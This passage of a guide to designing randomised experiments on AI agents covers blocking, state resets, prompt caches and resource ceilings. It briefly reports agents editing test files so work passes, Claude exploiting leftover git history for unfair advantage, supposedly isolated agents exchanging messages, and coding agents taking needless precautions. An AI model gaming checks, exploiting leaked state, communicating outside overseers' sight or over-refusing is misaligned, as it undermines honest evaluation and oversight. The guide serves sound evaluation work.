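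Simultaneous runs can also deal with drift that is too fast for blocks. If an agent needs 20 minutes per run, a block of two takes 40 minutes, and a ten-minute slowdown will usually affect only one of the runs. Since the order is random, the slowdown is equally likely to affect either condition, so it adds noise but not bias. Blocks with many conditions are more exposed to drift because they take longer. Ten conditions at 20 minutes each would take more than three hours, long enough for the service to change considerably between the first run and the last.

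In *Duet Benchmarking*, Bulej, Horký and colleagues (2020) measured how much simultaneous runs can help when benchmarking conventional software. They ran two copies of a program in parallel on one virtual machine, each on its own processor core, synchronised them so that each measured operation started at the same time in both, and analysed the ratio of the two running times. Compared with randomised interleaving, which they call the best practice of the time, this made confidence intervals 5.03 times narrower on average for one collection of benchmarks and 37.4 times narrower for another. Almost all of the gain disappeared when they paired measurements taken at different moments, so the improvement came from exposing both copies to the same interference. The method requires a machine that can run both copies at once.

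Agent experiments would probably gain much less from running a block's runs at the same time. In those benchmarks, most of the variation came from the machine, and it affected both copies when they ran side by side. Most of the variation in whether an agent edits a test file probably comes from random sampling in the model, which two simultaneous runs do not share. Two requests sent to a commercial model at the same moment may also go to different servers, one faulty and one healthy. Starting a block's runs together is still sensible if enough machines are available, but it does not remove the need for more blocks.

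### An experiment with four conditions per block

In *Token Reduction Is Not Cost Reduction*, Weinberger and Hozez (2026) used randomised blocks to test whether software that shortens what a coding agent reads also reduces the bill. Shortening long test logs and file listings seems an obvious way to save money because the agent resends its context at every turn. Developers of such software usually report how many tokens it removes rather than the money saved.

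The experiment compared Claude Code on its own with Claude Code using RTK, RTK-ML or Headroom. RTK rewrites shell commands so that a separate program can compress their output before the model receives it. RTK-ML is an experimental build of RTK with nine more features, including one that ranks search results by their relevance to the request. Headroom sits between the agent and the model's API and modifies requests before they reach the model.

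Each block consisted of one task, one model, one level of reasoning effort and one repetition. Within the block, all four conditions ran in random order from identical fresh copies of the repository. Of the three models, Claude Haiku 4.5 ran at five levels of effort and Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 ran at two, although not every task ran at every level. Weinberger and Hozez fixed the tasks, the rules for judging success and the analysis plan before the runs, but did not register them publicly.

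Weinberger and Hozez carried out 2,908 runs and analysed 2,848 of them, 712 under each of four conditions, on 103 tasks from seven repositories. They excluded one defective task, the calibration runs, and runs that failed because of the infrastructure. They found five kinds of error in the grading programs, corrected them, and rescored the saved outputs of all four conditions so that the corrections could not favour one condition.

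| Condition | Successful runs | Mean turns per run | Change in cost per task (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code alone | 96.2% | 4.46 | (baseline) |
| RTK | 96.4% | 4.32 | −2.7% (−5.6 to −0.1) |
| RTK-ML | 97.5% | 4.69 | +6.8% (+2.8 to +11.3) |
| Headroom | 97.8% | 4.20 | +48.4% (+42.3 to +55.0) |

RTK-ML cut the estimated number of tokens in tool outputs by 38.4%, from 5.62 million to 3.46 million, but the cost rose by 6.8%, so measuring only the tokens removed would have wrongly suggested a saving. The token reduction comes from comparing the text before and after compression within the RTK-ML runs, so it does not depend on the blocks. The cost increase comes from comparing RTK-ML runs with baseline runs in the same blocks, so it includes the effect of everything the agent did differently because of the compression.

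In a sample of sessions, tool outputs accounted for about 3.3% of the cost, while the system prompt and tool definitions accounted for 74.7%. Removing 38.4% of the tool output could therefore save only about 1.3% of the total. The RTK-ML runs also took 5% more turns on average, which is enough to cancel a saving of that size. Weinberger and Hozez found more diagnosis and testing in these runs and suggest this as the mechanism, but they treat it as an observation. Random assignment supports the claim that switching from plain Claude Code to RTK-ML raised the cost, but it does not establish that the extra turns were the reason or which of the nine added features was responsible.

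The increase also appeared on 27 tasks that Weinberger and Hozez had held back and frozen in advance, where it was 9.1% (interval 2.4% to 16.9%). It varied between models, with cost rising by 8.3% for Sonnet 5 at high effort, while the estimate for Haiku 4.5 at high effort was −1.6% (interval −12.5% to +7.3%). The small saving from plain RTK is less certain, because its interval on the held-back tasks included zero.

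Each condition should have occupied each of the four positions in a block about 178 times, but the actual counts ranged from 147 to 221. Weinberger and Hozez explain that their procedure did not balance positions. But if it had drawn each order independently and with equal probabilities, a count of 221 would be very unlikely, at 3.7 standard deviations above 178. Perhaps some blocks shared a draw, for instance because several repetitions of a task used the same seed. The effect on the result is probably minor. Mean cost differed by 9% between the cheapest and most expensive positions, so moving 6% of a condition's runs from one to the other would change its average cost by about half a percent. Weinberger and Hozez also found no sign that the provider's prompt cache had carried over from one run to the next.

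Weinberger and Hozez later tested Headroom on a different agent, OpenAI's Codex, with 40 new pairs of runs in random order. Headroom reduced the estimated cost by 12.5%, but the runs took more than three times as long. Each condition solved 39 of the 40 tasks. In eight pairs, the grading program at first failed because it could not find the software it needed. Weinberger and Hozez regraded all 16 saved results without repeating any runs, which kept every pair intact. In Claude Code, Headroom had increased the cost by 48.4%, so a well-controlled comparison on one agent may reveal little about another.

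Weinberger and Hozez also compared Headroom with RTK in Codex on 12 of the tasks, but the two had run in separate campaigns. Headroom was 19.5% cheaper than its own baseline, and RTK was 10.5% cheaper than its own. Comparing each tool with a baseline from the same campaign removes any drift that affects baseline and treatment equally. Weinberger and Hozez still decline to attribute the gap to the tools alone, because Headroom and RTK were not randomly assigned within the same blocks.

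### When one draw covers many calls

In the invented experiment, each coin toss assigns two runs. Sometimes switching conditions less often is more practical, so one random draw decides the condition for a whole group of runs or calls.

Panossian (2026), in *Does the way we write a theory change the program*, asked whether the format of a written theory affects the program a model builds from it. One format was connected prose, and the other put the same content under labels stating what to hold fixed, what to change and which response to expect. Panossian wanted to know whether the labels would lead two OpenAI models to write programs that behaved more alike.

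In each of the 16 blocks, one slot received the prose format and the other the labelled format. Each slot was a group of ten requests, in which each of the two models translated each of five theories. The experiment therefore made 16 × 2 × 10 = 320 requests but only 16 random decisions, one per block. The plan allowed only one draw of random bits, which came from a public source run by the US standards agency NIST. NIST published the bits after Panossian had sealed the plan with a timestamp.

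Panossian gives the effective sample size as 16, not 320, because the ten calls in a slot all received the same format from the same coin flip and are therefore repeated measurements of one random assignment. The calls also had to be grouped because the outcome was the similarity between programs written by different models, which had to be calculated from the whole block. The result did not support the hypothesis. One measure of similarity improved, but the experiment missed most of the criteria Panossian had set in advance.

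The same situation could easily arise with the 400 bug repairs. Suppose changing the agent's instructions means rebuilding a machine image, which takes half an hour. The experimenter might then run ten repositories under one condition, rebuild the image and run the same ten under the other, tossing a coin to decide which condition goes first. The experiment would still have 400 runs and five repetitions per repository, but 20 coin tosses instead of 200. A fault that lasted for one batch would affect ten runs of the same condition, so the experimenter would have to treat each pair of batches as one block and compare the two conditions over 20 blocks.

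## What must be reset for a run to start fresh?

Randomising the order of runs within a block does not remove the effect of one run on the next. Suppose the two runs of a block in the invented experiment share a working copy, the folder of files that the agent edits, and nobody restores it between runs. A run scores 1 if any original test file has changed by the time it stops. If no run undoes an earlier edit, the second run scores 1 whenever the first run edited a test, even if the second agent edits none. If the probability of scoring 1 from a fresh working copy is 0.6 under A and 0.2 under B, a B run in the second slot scores 1 with probability 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.68, and so does an A run, because 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.6 is also 0.68. Averaged over both orders, the rate is 0.64 for A and 0.44 for B, so the sentence forbidding test edits appears to lower the rate by 20 percentage points instead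 of 40.

Comparing the slots would expose this mistake, because A and B differ by 40 points in the first slot and by zero in the second. Weaker carry-over would be much harder to see, so it is better to prevent carry-over in the first place.

### The places where state can survive

Starting a new conversation prevents only one of the ways an earlier run can affect a later one. The table lists the main ways. A checksum is a short code calculated from a file's contents, so it changes if the contents change.

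| What can survive | How it reaches the model | Reset | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation history | The harness sends earlier messages with each request | New conversation for every run | Save each run's first request and compare it with the template |
| Memory files | The harness or the agent reads notes from an earlier session | Empty memory folder, or the same saved one | List the folder's contents before the run |
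| User configuration and instruction files | The harness adds them to the prompt or follows their settings | New configuration directory for every run | Compare checksums and first requests |
| Working copy and version history | The agent opens files or reads the log of past changes | New copy from a fixed image | Compare checksums, and list saved versions and branches |
| Outside accounts and services | Tool calls return records that an earlier run created | New test account, restored database or simulated service | Export the records before the run |
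| Provider caches | The text stays the same, but its price and speed change | Waiting, or changing the start of the prompt | Read the cached-token counts in the provider's usage records |

An experimenter can test most of these resets together before the real runs begin. During a practice run, they plant a different nonsense word in each place, such as the memory folder, a configuration file, the version history and a record in an outside service. They then reset everything in the usual way, start another run, and tell the agent to search for the words. If the agent finds one, the word's location shows which reset failed. Finding none is less conclusive, because something could still survive in a place where nobody planted a word.

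### One conversation or many

When psychologists began giving language models experiments designed for people, they had to decide how to handle conversation history. *MacBehaviour* (Duan, Li and Cai, 2024) describes a software package that can start a new conversation for each trial or present many trials in one conversation. In the paper's example, a model completes sentences about people with invented names, and the experimenter records whether it writes "he" or "she". One of the validation studies presented 32 sentences in a single conversation.

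In the long conversation, each request contains all the earlier sentences and the model's answers. If the model has called Pelcra "she", that answer is part of the input when the next sentence introduces Steban. Duan and colleagues suggest using a long conversation for strict replications of human experiments, in which participants usually see many items, and for studying how earlier items affect later ones. The invented experiment serves neither purpose, so every repair gets its own conversation.

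### Memory and configuration

Many coding harnesses automatically load files at the start of a session, which may include notes the agent saved earlier, the user's general preferences, and an instruction file in the repository. Suppose an agent under condition A writes in its notes that a test is unreliable and that developers may change it. If a later B run loads those notes, its context contains both the prohibition on editing tests and a reason to edit one. An experimenter who checked only the user's message would still think the new conversation was fresh.

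Weinberger and Hozez gave every run its own home directory, the folder where programs keep a user's settings and history. They also removed all environment variables (settings that programs inherit from the system) belonging to Claude Code or the compression tools, except the key for the model service. They allowed only the project's settings, so that no commands from a user's personal setup could run automatically.

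The experiment needed these precautions because the conditions it compared consisted of such settings. RTK works through a command that the harness runs before each tool call, and Headroom works through an environment variable that redirects requests to a different address. If that variable had stayed set after a Headroom run, the next run labelled as plain Claude Code would also have used Headroom.

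The experimenter must decide separately whether to keep instruction files that are inside the repository. A file that is the same at the start of every run is part of the task and cannot carry anything over between runs. It can still interfere with the comparison, for example if it contains an instruction to update the tests after every change, which contradicts the sentence in condition B. The experimenter can remove such files or switch off their automatic loading, but this makes the task less like ordinary use. If the files stay, the reset must restore them, because the agent can edit them.

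### Version history

Most software projects use git, a program that stores earlier versions of the files with messages describing each change. Restoring the original files does not necessarily erase what a run added to this record. The agent may have saved its repair as a commit (a recorded version) on a new branch, where a later agent can find it.

Anthropic's guide to evaluating agents reports that in some internal evaluations, Claude gained an unfair advantage on some tasks by examining the git history left by previous trials. This is evidence that agents use such traces, but Anthropic does not give the number of tasks or the size of the advantage, so the case does not show how much the traces distort a typical experiment. The guide recommends starting every trial from a clean environment and warns that leftover files, cached data or exhausted resources can cause several runs to fail together.

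In the invented experiment, commits from earlier runs could lower or raise the rate of test edits. An agent that finds a finished repair may copy it and have no reason to touch the tests. If the old commit also deleted a failing test, the agent may copy the deletion. Copying the repository afresh from an untouched image before every run prevents both. A new folder alone may not, because several git working folders can share one history.

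### A new container for every run

*ParanoiaEval* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a study of needless caution in coding agents, used a more complete reset. It has 200 pairs of tasks, and each pair has two versions of a task that differ by a single fact. In one version, for instance, the repository has a service that automatically runs all the tests on every proposed change, so an agent that also runs them all duplicates work. Eight models attempted all 400 versions three times each, making 9,600 runs.

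Every run began in a new container, a closed-off environment with its own file system, created from a stored image of the repository. Each run also had its own configuration directory, so that conversation state, cached context and changed files could not pass from one run to another. Before the runs, Luo and colleagues installed the required software and removed instruction files written for particular coding assistants from the repositories. They allowed network access only to the model provider's service, and the agent could not open the reference solution, the other version of its task or files from other runs.

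The results provide a rough check on the isolation. Models took the unnecessary precaution less often when the evidence ruled it out, and the size of this reduction did not differ detectably between the three rounds of runs (p = 0.43). If the rounds took place one after another and traces of old runs had accumulated, the reduction might have changed from round to round. But this comparison would not detect a leak that affected all three rounds equally, so the main evidence for isolation is how Luo and colleagues built the environments.

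A fresh container also can't correct a starting image that reveals too much. In 89 of the pairs, the fact that differs is in the repository, and Luo and colleagues created one version by adding a commit that removes or reverses it. In the automatic tests example, the commit deletes the folder that defines the tests. An agent that read the log could learn that somebody had recently deleted them, which might make it more cautious than it would be in a repository that never had tests. An experimenter can avoid this by making the change first and then starting a new commit history for each version.

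### Accounts and services outside the container

Replacing a container does not undo what an agent did outside it. If the repair agent can post comments on a project's issue tracker, the agent in a B run may read an explanation of the bug that the agent in an earlier A run posted. Using a separate test account for each run helps only if each account's posts are hidden from the others. Otherwise the experimenter needs a private copy of the service and must restore its database before every run.

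Blocking the network is simpler, and it suits bug-repair tasks whose software is already in the image. But if the agents in an experiment like Hagar's had to search the live web for news, blocking the network would defeat the experiment's purpose. The experimenter could instead serve a stored collection of pages, or allow web access but forbid the agent to publish anything.

Barriers of this kind need testing from inside a run, for example by trying to reach another run's container. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI agents, reported in August 2026 that supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages.

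### How shared history changes results

*AgentStream* (Yan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) compared agents that start each task with no stored experience against agents that learn from earlier tasks. The comparison covered three models, five methods of storing experience and 50 tasks from each of six benchmarks. The methods ranged from rewriting the agent's instructions to saving notes and retrieving the relevant ones later.

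Yan and colleagues tested three ways of sharing history between tasks. In Isolated, an agent accumulates experience over the 50 tasks of one benchmark and starts again for the next, so tasks within a benchmark still share history. In Sequential, the agent carries its experience through all six benchmarks in a fixed order. In Interleaved, all 300 tasks are shuffled into one stream. The table gives success rates averaged over the six benchmarks, and changes in percentage points averaged over the five methods.

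| Model | No shared history | Change, Isolated | Change, Sequential | Change, Interleaved | Range over all methods and arrangements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 45.8% | −0.35 | −0.78 | −0.62 | 42.4% to 50.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56.6% | +2.71 | +1.98 | +2.41 | 56.4% to 62.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 63.9% | +1.75 | +1.05 | +0.90 | 61.9% to 67.0% |

The average changes are too small to support firm conclusions about which models benefit. The baseline scores seem to come from one run per task, because on the five benchmarks other than AppWorld they are all multiples of 2%, as they would be after a single pass through 50 tasks. Bjarnason and colleagues found, on a larger set of tasks, that scores from single runs can differ by several points without any change to the agent.

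The range within each model is more informative. With ACE, a method that writes lessons into the agent's instructions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 67.0% when the lessons came from the same benchmark and 61.9% when they came from all six. The model, method and tasks were the same in both cases. An experimenter who later discovered a leak of history therefore could not correct for it by subtracting a standard amount, because neither the size nor the direction of its effect is predictable.

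Shared history can also make results depend on the order of the tasks. On a benchmark of telephone-company customer service, GPT-5.4 with a note-taking method called A-Mem averaged 50.0% over three task orders, with a spread of ±36.2 points. This was the largest spread in the study, and most of the others were below 10 points. If the 50 tasks had been independent, each with an even chance of success, the standard deviation between orders would have been about 7 points. Perhaps a good or bad note early in a run affected many of the tasks after it.

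Yan and colleagues found that history can change success rates by several points in either direction, but they studied systems designed to reuse experience. Their results don't show how much an accidental leak would change success rates. A stray file from an earlier run will often have no effect, because the agent never opens it.

### The prompt cache

Model providers often keep a processed copy of the beginning of a prompt for a few minutes. When another request starts with exactly the same text, the provider can reuse the copy, which costs less and is usually faster than processing the text again. The model receives the same input either way, so the cache should not affect whether an agent edits a test file, unless the run has a time limit and the difference in speed changes how far the agent gets.

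The cache was a serious concern for Weinberger and Hozez because they were measuring the cost of a run. Adding text to the cache costs 1.25 times the normal input price, and reading it back costs 0.1 times that price. These two charges made up about 80% of the bill. A run could therefore look cheap because the previous run had already added the same text to the cache. New home directories and working copies don't prevent this, because the cache is on the provider's servers.

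Running the experiment in blocks made such sharing more likely, because all four runs in a block worked on the same task in quick succession. The median gap between consecutive runs was 10.8 seconds, and 90% of the gaps were at most 28.6 seconds. All 2,136 pairs of consecutive runs within blocks fell inside the cache's five-minute lifetime, so Weinberger and Hozez could not compare them with pairs run further apart.

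The researchers checked whether the order of runs mattered. If a run lowers the cost of later runs in its block, each compression tool should look cheaper when it runs after plain Claude Code than when it runs before it.

| Tool | Change in cost, tool before plain Claude Code | Change in cost, tool after plain Claude Code | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTK | −4.4% | −1.6% | −2.8 (−9.5 to +3.8) |
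| RTK-ML | +11.5% | +4.0% | +7.5 (−2.3 to +18.0) |
| Headroom | +47.3% | +49.7% | −2.4 (−17.6 to +12.0) |

Only RTK-ML shows the pattern that carry-over would produce, and all three intervals include zero. But the interval for RTK-ML extends to 18 points, while the tool increased cost by 6.8% overall, so the check could have missed an order effect larger than the tool's own effect.

Weinberger and Hozez also counted the tokens that each run added to the cache. If later runs had reused text from earlier ones, they should have added fewer, but runs in the second, third and fourth slots added 3.7% more than runs in the first. This suggests that runs did not reuse text specific to one task, such as the contents of its files. It is weaker evidence about the system prompt and tool definitions, which hardly depend on the task and accounted for 92% of the tokens read from the cache in a sample of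 sessions. If each block started within five minutes of the previous one, even the first run of a block could have read this text from the cache, and comparing the slots would not reveal the reuse.

Weinberger and Hozez conclude that they found no sign of carry-over but cannot rule it out, and the data support no stronger conclusion. The random order gives some protection, because if every run lowers the cost of the next by the same amount, whatever their conditions, all conditions benefit equally in the long run. This protection fails if some conditions share cached text more easily than others. For example, if Headroom changed the beginning of the prompt, a Headroom run could not reuse text from the other three conditions, although they could reuse one another's. Headroom would then look more expensive than it would if the runs were widely separated.

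Waiting more than five minutes between runs would prevent sharing, but it would also move the runs of a block further apart and expose them to more drift, which blocks are meant to limit. If the runs took place one at a time, a five-minute pause for each of the 2,848 analysed runs would add about 237 hours, or almost ten days. Another option is to start each run's prompt with a different random string, so that it cannot match an earlier run's text. That would raise the cost of every run above what ordinary users pay.

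Recording the cached tokens and keeping the runs close together is the better choice for the invented experiment, because its outcome is a test edit, not a price.

### Servers and rate limits

Parallel runs in separate containers can still use up a shared rate limit. Giving each condition its own account would separate the limits, but the accounts might have different allowances, which would add a difference between the conditions. If several accounts are necessary, the experimenter should assign runs to them at random.

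When several runs share one computer, the experimenter can limit the processors and memory each container uses. Luo and colleagues set the limits at three processors and 3 GiB. A limit stops one agent from using all the machine's resources, but it does not guarantee that each agent gets its share if the machine is overloaded. An overloaded server at the model provider can still affect several runs at once. The experimenter cannot reset a service shared with other customers, but can record each run's delays and rejected requests and compare them between conditions.

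### Agents that keep their memory

People use agents that have saved preferences, notes from last week and a conversation that is already hours long. Runs from an empty state may therefore describe an agent that hardly anyone uses, which is a problem when the question is how an agent behaves in practice. A prompt sentence that prevents test edits in a fresh context might have much less influence after 200 tool calls.

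The usual reply is that a run can start fresh and still have a history. The experimenter can save a realistic history once and start every run from an identical copy, or compare two histories as two conditions. In both cases, no run adds to another's history.

In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) used this approach to study whether long coding sessions change how models talk about themselves. They collected 57 real sessions from volunteers, copied the conversation at several points and added a question to the copy, such as which programming language the model likes best. They discarded the copy after the answer, so no question could affect a later one. For comparison, they asked the same questions after meaningless filler text with the same length and number of turns.

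A model might reply that it has no preferences after the filler but name Python after the real session. Another model scored each answer from 0 to 3 on how closely it matched an assistant's usual manner. For 17 of 23 models, the score was at least 0.30 points lower after the real session than after the filler.

The comparison of 23 models used only one session, so it gives little evidence of how the effect varies between histories. Ding and colleagues found similar shifts when they used shuffled text from a real session or text from an unrelated one, so the change seems to come from coding material in general rather than the events of a particular session. Answering questions about favourite languages is also quite different from editing test files, although the same histories made some models worse at following a simple rule about output format.

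Copying the conversation was enough because the models only had to answer a question. If an agent acts on files, the experimenter needs a saved copy of everything it can reach. To test the sentence about test files halfway through a repair, the experimenter would save the conversation, the working copy, the memory files and any outside records at the same moment. One A run and one B run would then start from the restored copies, with the sentence added only to B. Restoring the conversation without the files would leave the agent with a record of edits that no longer exist.

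Ye (2026), in *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents*, branched from saved sessions to test how agents react when a tool stops working. The agent coordinates meetings with three groups of interchangeable tools. Only one group works at any time, and nothing tells the agent when the working group changes. After 40 turns, Ye saved the session and continued it in three ways: the working group changed to one that had worked before, changed to one that had never worked, or stayed the same. The tools were simulations that kept no records, so saving the session and the tool order was enough to give each continuation the same starting point.

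Accuracy was the share of tool calls that went to the working group after each change, with these shares multiplied together over the changes so far. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, accuracy averaged 0.82 when the working group stayed the same at turn 40, 0.41 when the working group switched back to an earlier one and 0.38 when it switched to a new one. All three branches had the same first 40 turns, so luck in those turns cannot explain the gap.

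The openings did affect overall accuracy. DeepSeek-V4-Pro tended to commit to one group early and keep using it, so branches from the same opening resembled one another. Ye ran 16 openings per model with nine end points each, including further branches at turn 65, and calculated the uncertainty by resampling the 16 openings, not the 144 end points. Likewise, 100 pairs of runs from a single saved bug repair would give a precise answer only about that moment in that session, so an experimenter needs many saved sessions to learn about long sessions in general.

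Branching works only if the conditions begin to differ after the saved point. If they differ in how the agent takes notes, or in an instruction that applies from the first turn, the condition shapes the history, so the whole session must count as one run. Each stream of tasks in the study by Yan and colleagues is a run in this sense. Every combination of model, method and arrangement used three task orders, which gives three streams each in Sequential and Interleaved, and three per benchmark in Isolated. Tasks within a stream share a history, so they are not independent observations.

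Suppose the agent in the invented experiment keeps its notes while it repairs all 40 repositories in a row, and the experimenter wants to know how the sentence affects such an agent. The experimenter would then do the reset between sessions of 40 repairs instead of between repairs. Both sessions in a block would use the same order of repositories, with a new random order for each block. The same 400 repairs would count as ten runs in five blocks.

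## Where should limits on tokens, time and machine resources be set?

Two runs that start from the same clean state can end for different reasons. In one, the agent finishes its repair, and in the other, the harness stops it at the fiftieth turn. If the agent had not yet reached the tests when the harness stopped it, the run scores 0, the same as a run in which the agent obeyed the prohibition.

### What happens at each ceiling

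Most agent runs have several limits. In *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?*, Nabi, Ul Alam and colleagues (2026) tested a simple repair agent limited to 512 output tokens per reply, a context window of 16,384 tokens, ten turns and 40 minutes. Under some conditions, they also capped the total tokens for the run. The table lists the common limits and how they could affect the outcome of the invented experiment.

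| Ceiling | What happens when a run reaches it | Effect on the test-edit score |
|---|---|---|
| Output tokens per reply | The service stops the reply in the middle, sometimes inside a tool call | The edit in that reply does not happen unless the agent tries again |
| Tokens per run | The harness refuses the next call, or stops the run after the reply that crosses the limit | The files count as they are |
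| Context window | The harness summarises earlier turns and continues, or the run fails | The summary may omit the sentence forbidding test edits |
| Turns | The harness stops the run or asks for a final answer | The files count as they are |
| Clock time | The harness kills the agent, possibly in the middle of a command | A slow server can have the same effect as a slow agent |
| Money | The harness stops the run, but later if the provider's cache has lowered the price | The files count as they are |
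| Processors and memory | Too few processors slow commands down, and too little memory kills a command or the whole container | The files may disappear with the container |

Summarising differs from the others because the run continues with a changed context. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, a study from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) had the model summarise earlier turns whenever the context exceeded 130,000 tokens. If condition B made runs longer, more B runs would continue from a summary. An experimenter can keep the prohibition from being summarised by putting it in the system prompt, provided the harness resends that prompt in full.

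Harnesses also differ in what they do with unfinished work. Nabi and colleagues' harness ended a run when a reply took it past its token cap, without testing the program in that reply, so a correct repair could count as a failure. SWE-agent, another coding harness they describe, submits whatever edits exist when a run exceeds its dollar budget.

*What Moves the Pareto Frontier in Tool-Using Agents?* (Simhadri, 2026) stopped agents after seven tool steps and recorded a default answer. On FEVER, a benchmark in which the agent decides whether the evidence supports a claim, refutes it or is insufficient, the default was "not enough info". That is the right answer for some claims, so a stopped run could score as correct. On the question-answering benchmark HotPotQA, the default was an empty answer, which is always wrong. The same limit therefore reduces measured accuracy more on HotPotQA than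 on FEVER, even if it stops the same number of runs on both.

### Equal ceilings with unequal effects

A condition can change how much of a resource the agent uses, and small differences in turns become larger differences in tokens because the harness resends the context at every turn. Suppose the opening context holds 10,000 tokens and each turn adds 2,000. A run of T turns then sends the model a total of

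10,000 × T + 2,000 × T(T − 1)/2

input tokens, which is 580,000 for 20 turns and 792,000 for 24. If the added sentence makes the agent take 20% more turns, the run uses 37% more of a budget that counts input tokens.

The unit of a ceiling also affects which condition reaches it first. *Mine Odyssey* (2026), a benchmark of spatial tasks, ran Claude Opus 5 at several levels of reasoning effort. Between the lowest and the highest level, output grew from 73,200 to 249,900 tokens per task, but the number of turns grew by only 11%. A ceiling on output tokens would therefore stop many more runs at the highest level, while a ceiling on turns would affect the two levels more evenly. In other cases, a turn ceiling is less even than a token ceiling. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) found that agents with reasoning switched off compensate with longer runs. In *CLASHarness*, Gemini 3.5 Flash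 at high effort used up its steps in repetitive reasoning loops. Experimenters can't reliably predict such patterns, so they have to measure them.

Suppose that in the invented experiment a ceiling stops 10% of B runs and 2% of A runs before the agent has touched a test file, and that a quarter of the stopped runs would have edited one if allowed to continue. The ceiling lowers B's rate by 0.10 × 0.25 = 2.5 percentage points and A's by 0.02 × 0.25 = 0.5 points. With 200 runs per condition, that is five missing edits under B and one under A, so the ceiling alone makes the sentence look 2 points more effective.

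In general, write c for the share of runs that the ceiling stops before any test edit, and r for the share of those runs that would have ended with one. The ceiling changes the measured difference between B and A by

c(A) × r(A) − c(B) × r(B).

This can be nonzero even when c is the same under both conditions. If the ceiling stops 10% of runs under each condition, and the stopped runs would have edited tests 60% of the time under A and 20% under B, the measured rate of test editing falls by 6 points under A and 2 points under B. A true difference of −40 points is then measured as −36.

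The experimenter can count the share of runs that were stopped (c) but does not know what share of those would have gone on to change a test (r). Because r must lie between 0 and 1, c still limits how large the error can be. If 2% of A runs and 10% of B runs were stopped, a measured difference (B minus A) of −25 points could have been anywhere from −27 to −15 had every run finished. This range assumes that agents rarely change a test and later restore it, because a run stopped between those two steps is scored 1 when it would have finished with a 0.

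Whether these changes count as errors depends on the question. A company that always runs its agent with a limit of 50 turns may want to know what the sentence does under that limit, and the randomised comparison estimates this without bias. Someone who wants to know whether the sentence makes the agent leave tests alone throughout a complete repair needs a limit high enough for the runs to finish. Excluding the stopped runs doesn't help with either question, because the condition affects which runs remain.

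### A token cap, announced and unannounced

Nabi and colleagues studied how much a token cap reduces a coding agent's success and whether telling the agent about the cap helps. They expected the agent to do at least as well when told about the cap as when not told. They fixed and timestamped their protocol on 5 August 2026 but did not register it publicly, and they logged several later changes to it. Most of the study's 5,835 runs used a compressed version of Qwen3-Coder 30B, an open model, on ordinary processors. The agent received a short, faulty Python program, wrote a complete new version in each turn, and learned only how many hidden tests the new version passed.

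Nabi and colleagues needed three attempts to set the caps. Their first rule, based on percentiles from pilot runs, produced a medium cap too small for a single call on seven of the 11 pilot tasks in one set. They then defined the tight, medium and generous caps as one, two and four times the number of tokens used in a typical first attempt. In the larger set of tasks, the tight cap of 766 tokens was still too small for a first call on 24 of the 164 tasks, so they raised it to 1,000. The medium cap for that set was 1,532 tokens.

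The main experiment ran 136 tasks four times under each of five conditions, or 544 runs per condition. For each task, the conditions ran in a fixed rotation.

| Cap enforced | Sentence added to the prompt | Runs that solved the task | Runs stopped by a token limit | Mean tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | None | 73.5% | 136 | 10,088 |
| No | States the cap | 76.5% | 121 | 9,281 |
| Yes | None | 53.5% | 253 | 630 |
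| Yes | Neutral (placebo) | 60.7% | 214 | 602 |
| Yes | States the cap | 57.9% | 229 | 609 |

Silently enforcing the medium cap lowered the success rate from 73.5% to 53.5%, a loss of 20.0 points (95% interval 15.4 to 25.0). It also reduced the tokens spent per solved task from 13,720 to 1,179. The "uncapped" runs had a hidden safety limit of 40,000 tokens, and a quarter of those without an added sentence reached it, so Nabi and colleagues say the true loss could be larger. If the 136 stopped runs used close to 40,000 tokens each, they account for over 90% of the tokens in that condition. Most of the saving would then come from stopping early on repairs that the agent failed to complete even with the larger limit.

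Announcing the cap showed no benefit over a neutral sentence that told the model only that the task belonged to a batch of automated program-repair evaluations. Compared with a silent cap and no added sentence, the announcement raised success by 4.4 points (interval 0.7 to 8.1) and the neutral sentence raised it by 7.2 points (4.0 to 10.5). Relative to the neutral sentence, the announcement changed success by −2.8 points (−6.2 to +0.7), and by −4.2 points (−8.1 to −0.2) at the tight cap. In a smaller test, success was 58.0% with a countdown of the remaining tokens at every turn and 58.7% with a neutral line in its place. Nabi and colleagues had set 10 points as the smallest benefit worth caring about, and their two large comparisons exclude a benefit of that size.

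The invented experiment has the same weakness that this placebo exposed. Only condition B adds a sentence, so a lower rate of test edits there might come from the prohibition or from any extra sentence. A third condition with a neutral sentence of similar length would separate the two explanations, but it would increase the total from 400 runs to 600.

It is unclear why a neutral sentence should help. Nabi and colleagues think that any addition to the prompt may shift what the model writes, but they tried only one neutral wording, and a mention of evaluation may have an effect of its own. Their counts show that in each of the three capped conditions, all 544 runs either solved the task or hit the cap, so the neutral sentence can only have helped by getting more runs to a correct program before the tokens ran out. It may have improved the repairs or merely shortened the replies. A condition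 with the neutral sentence and no cap would have helped to distinguish these explanations, but the study did not include one.

This estimate of the loss comes from a narrow setting. The tasks were repairs of single functions, and the medium cap allowed about two attempts, far fewer than most experimenters would give an agent. A smaller second model solved the task in 4 of its 36 uncapped runs and in none of its 108 capped runs. The experiment included no frontier models or repository-sized tasks.

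The evidence that success rises steadily with the cap is also thin. On the smaller set of 18 tasks, the agent solved 63.0%, 70.8% and 82.4% at the tight, medium and generous caps. On the larger set, with a silent cap and no added sentence, it solved 57.4% at the tight cap and 53.5% at the medium one, although the tight cap had three repetitions per task instead of four. Nabi and colleagues say that success follows the cap in both sets, but these two figures from the larger set do not fit that description.

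### Results that reverse as the ceiling rises

A single limit can also give the wrong idea of which condition is better. *LLM Capability Limits* (Liu, 2026), a mainly theoretical paper, includes an experiment in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved the same 64 generated problems at low and high reasoning effort under five limits on output tokens.

| Output limit (tokens) | Correct at low effort | Correct at high effort |
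|---|---|---|
| 512 | 0% | 0% |
| 1,024 | 54.7% | 75.0% |
| 2,048 | 96.9% | 81.3% |
| 4,096 | 98.4% | 96.9% |
| 8,192 | 98.4% | 100% |

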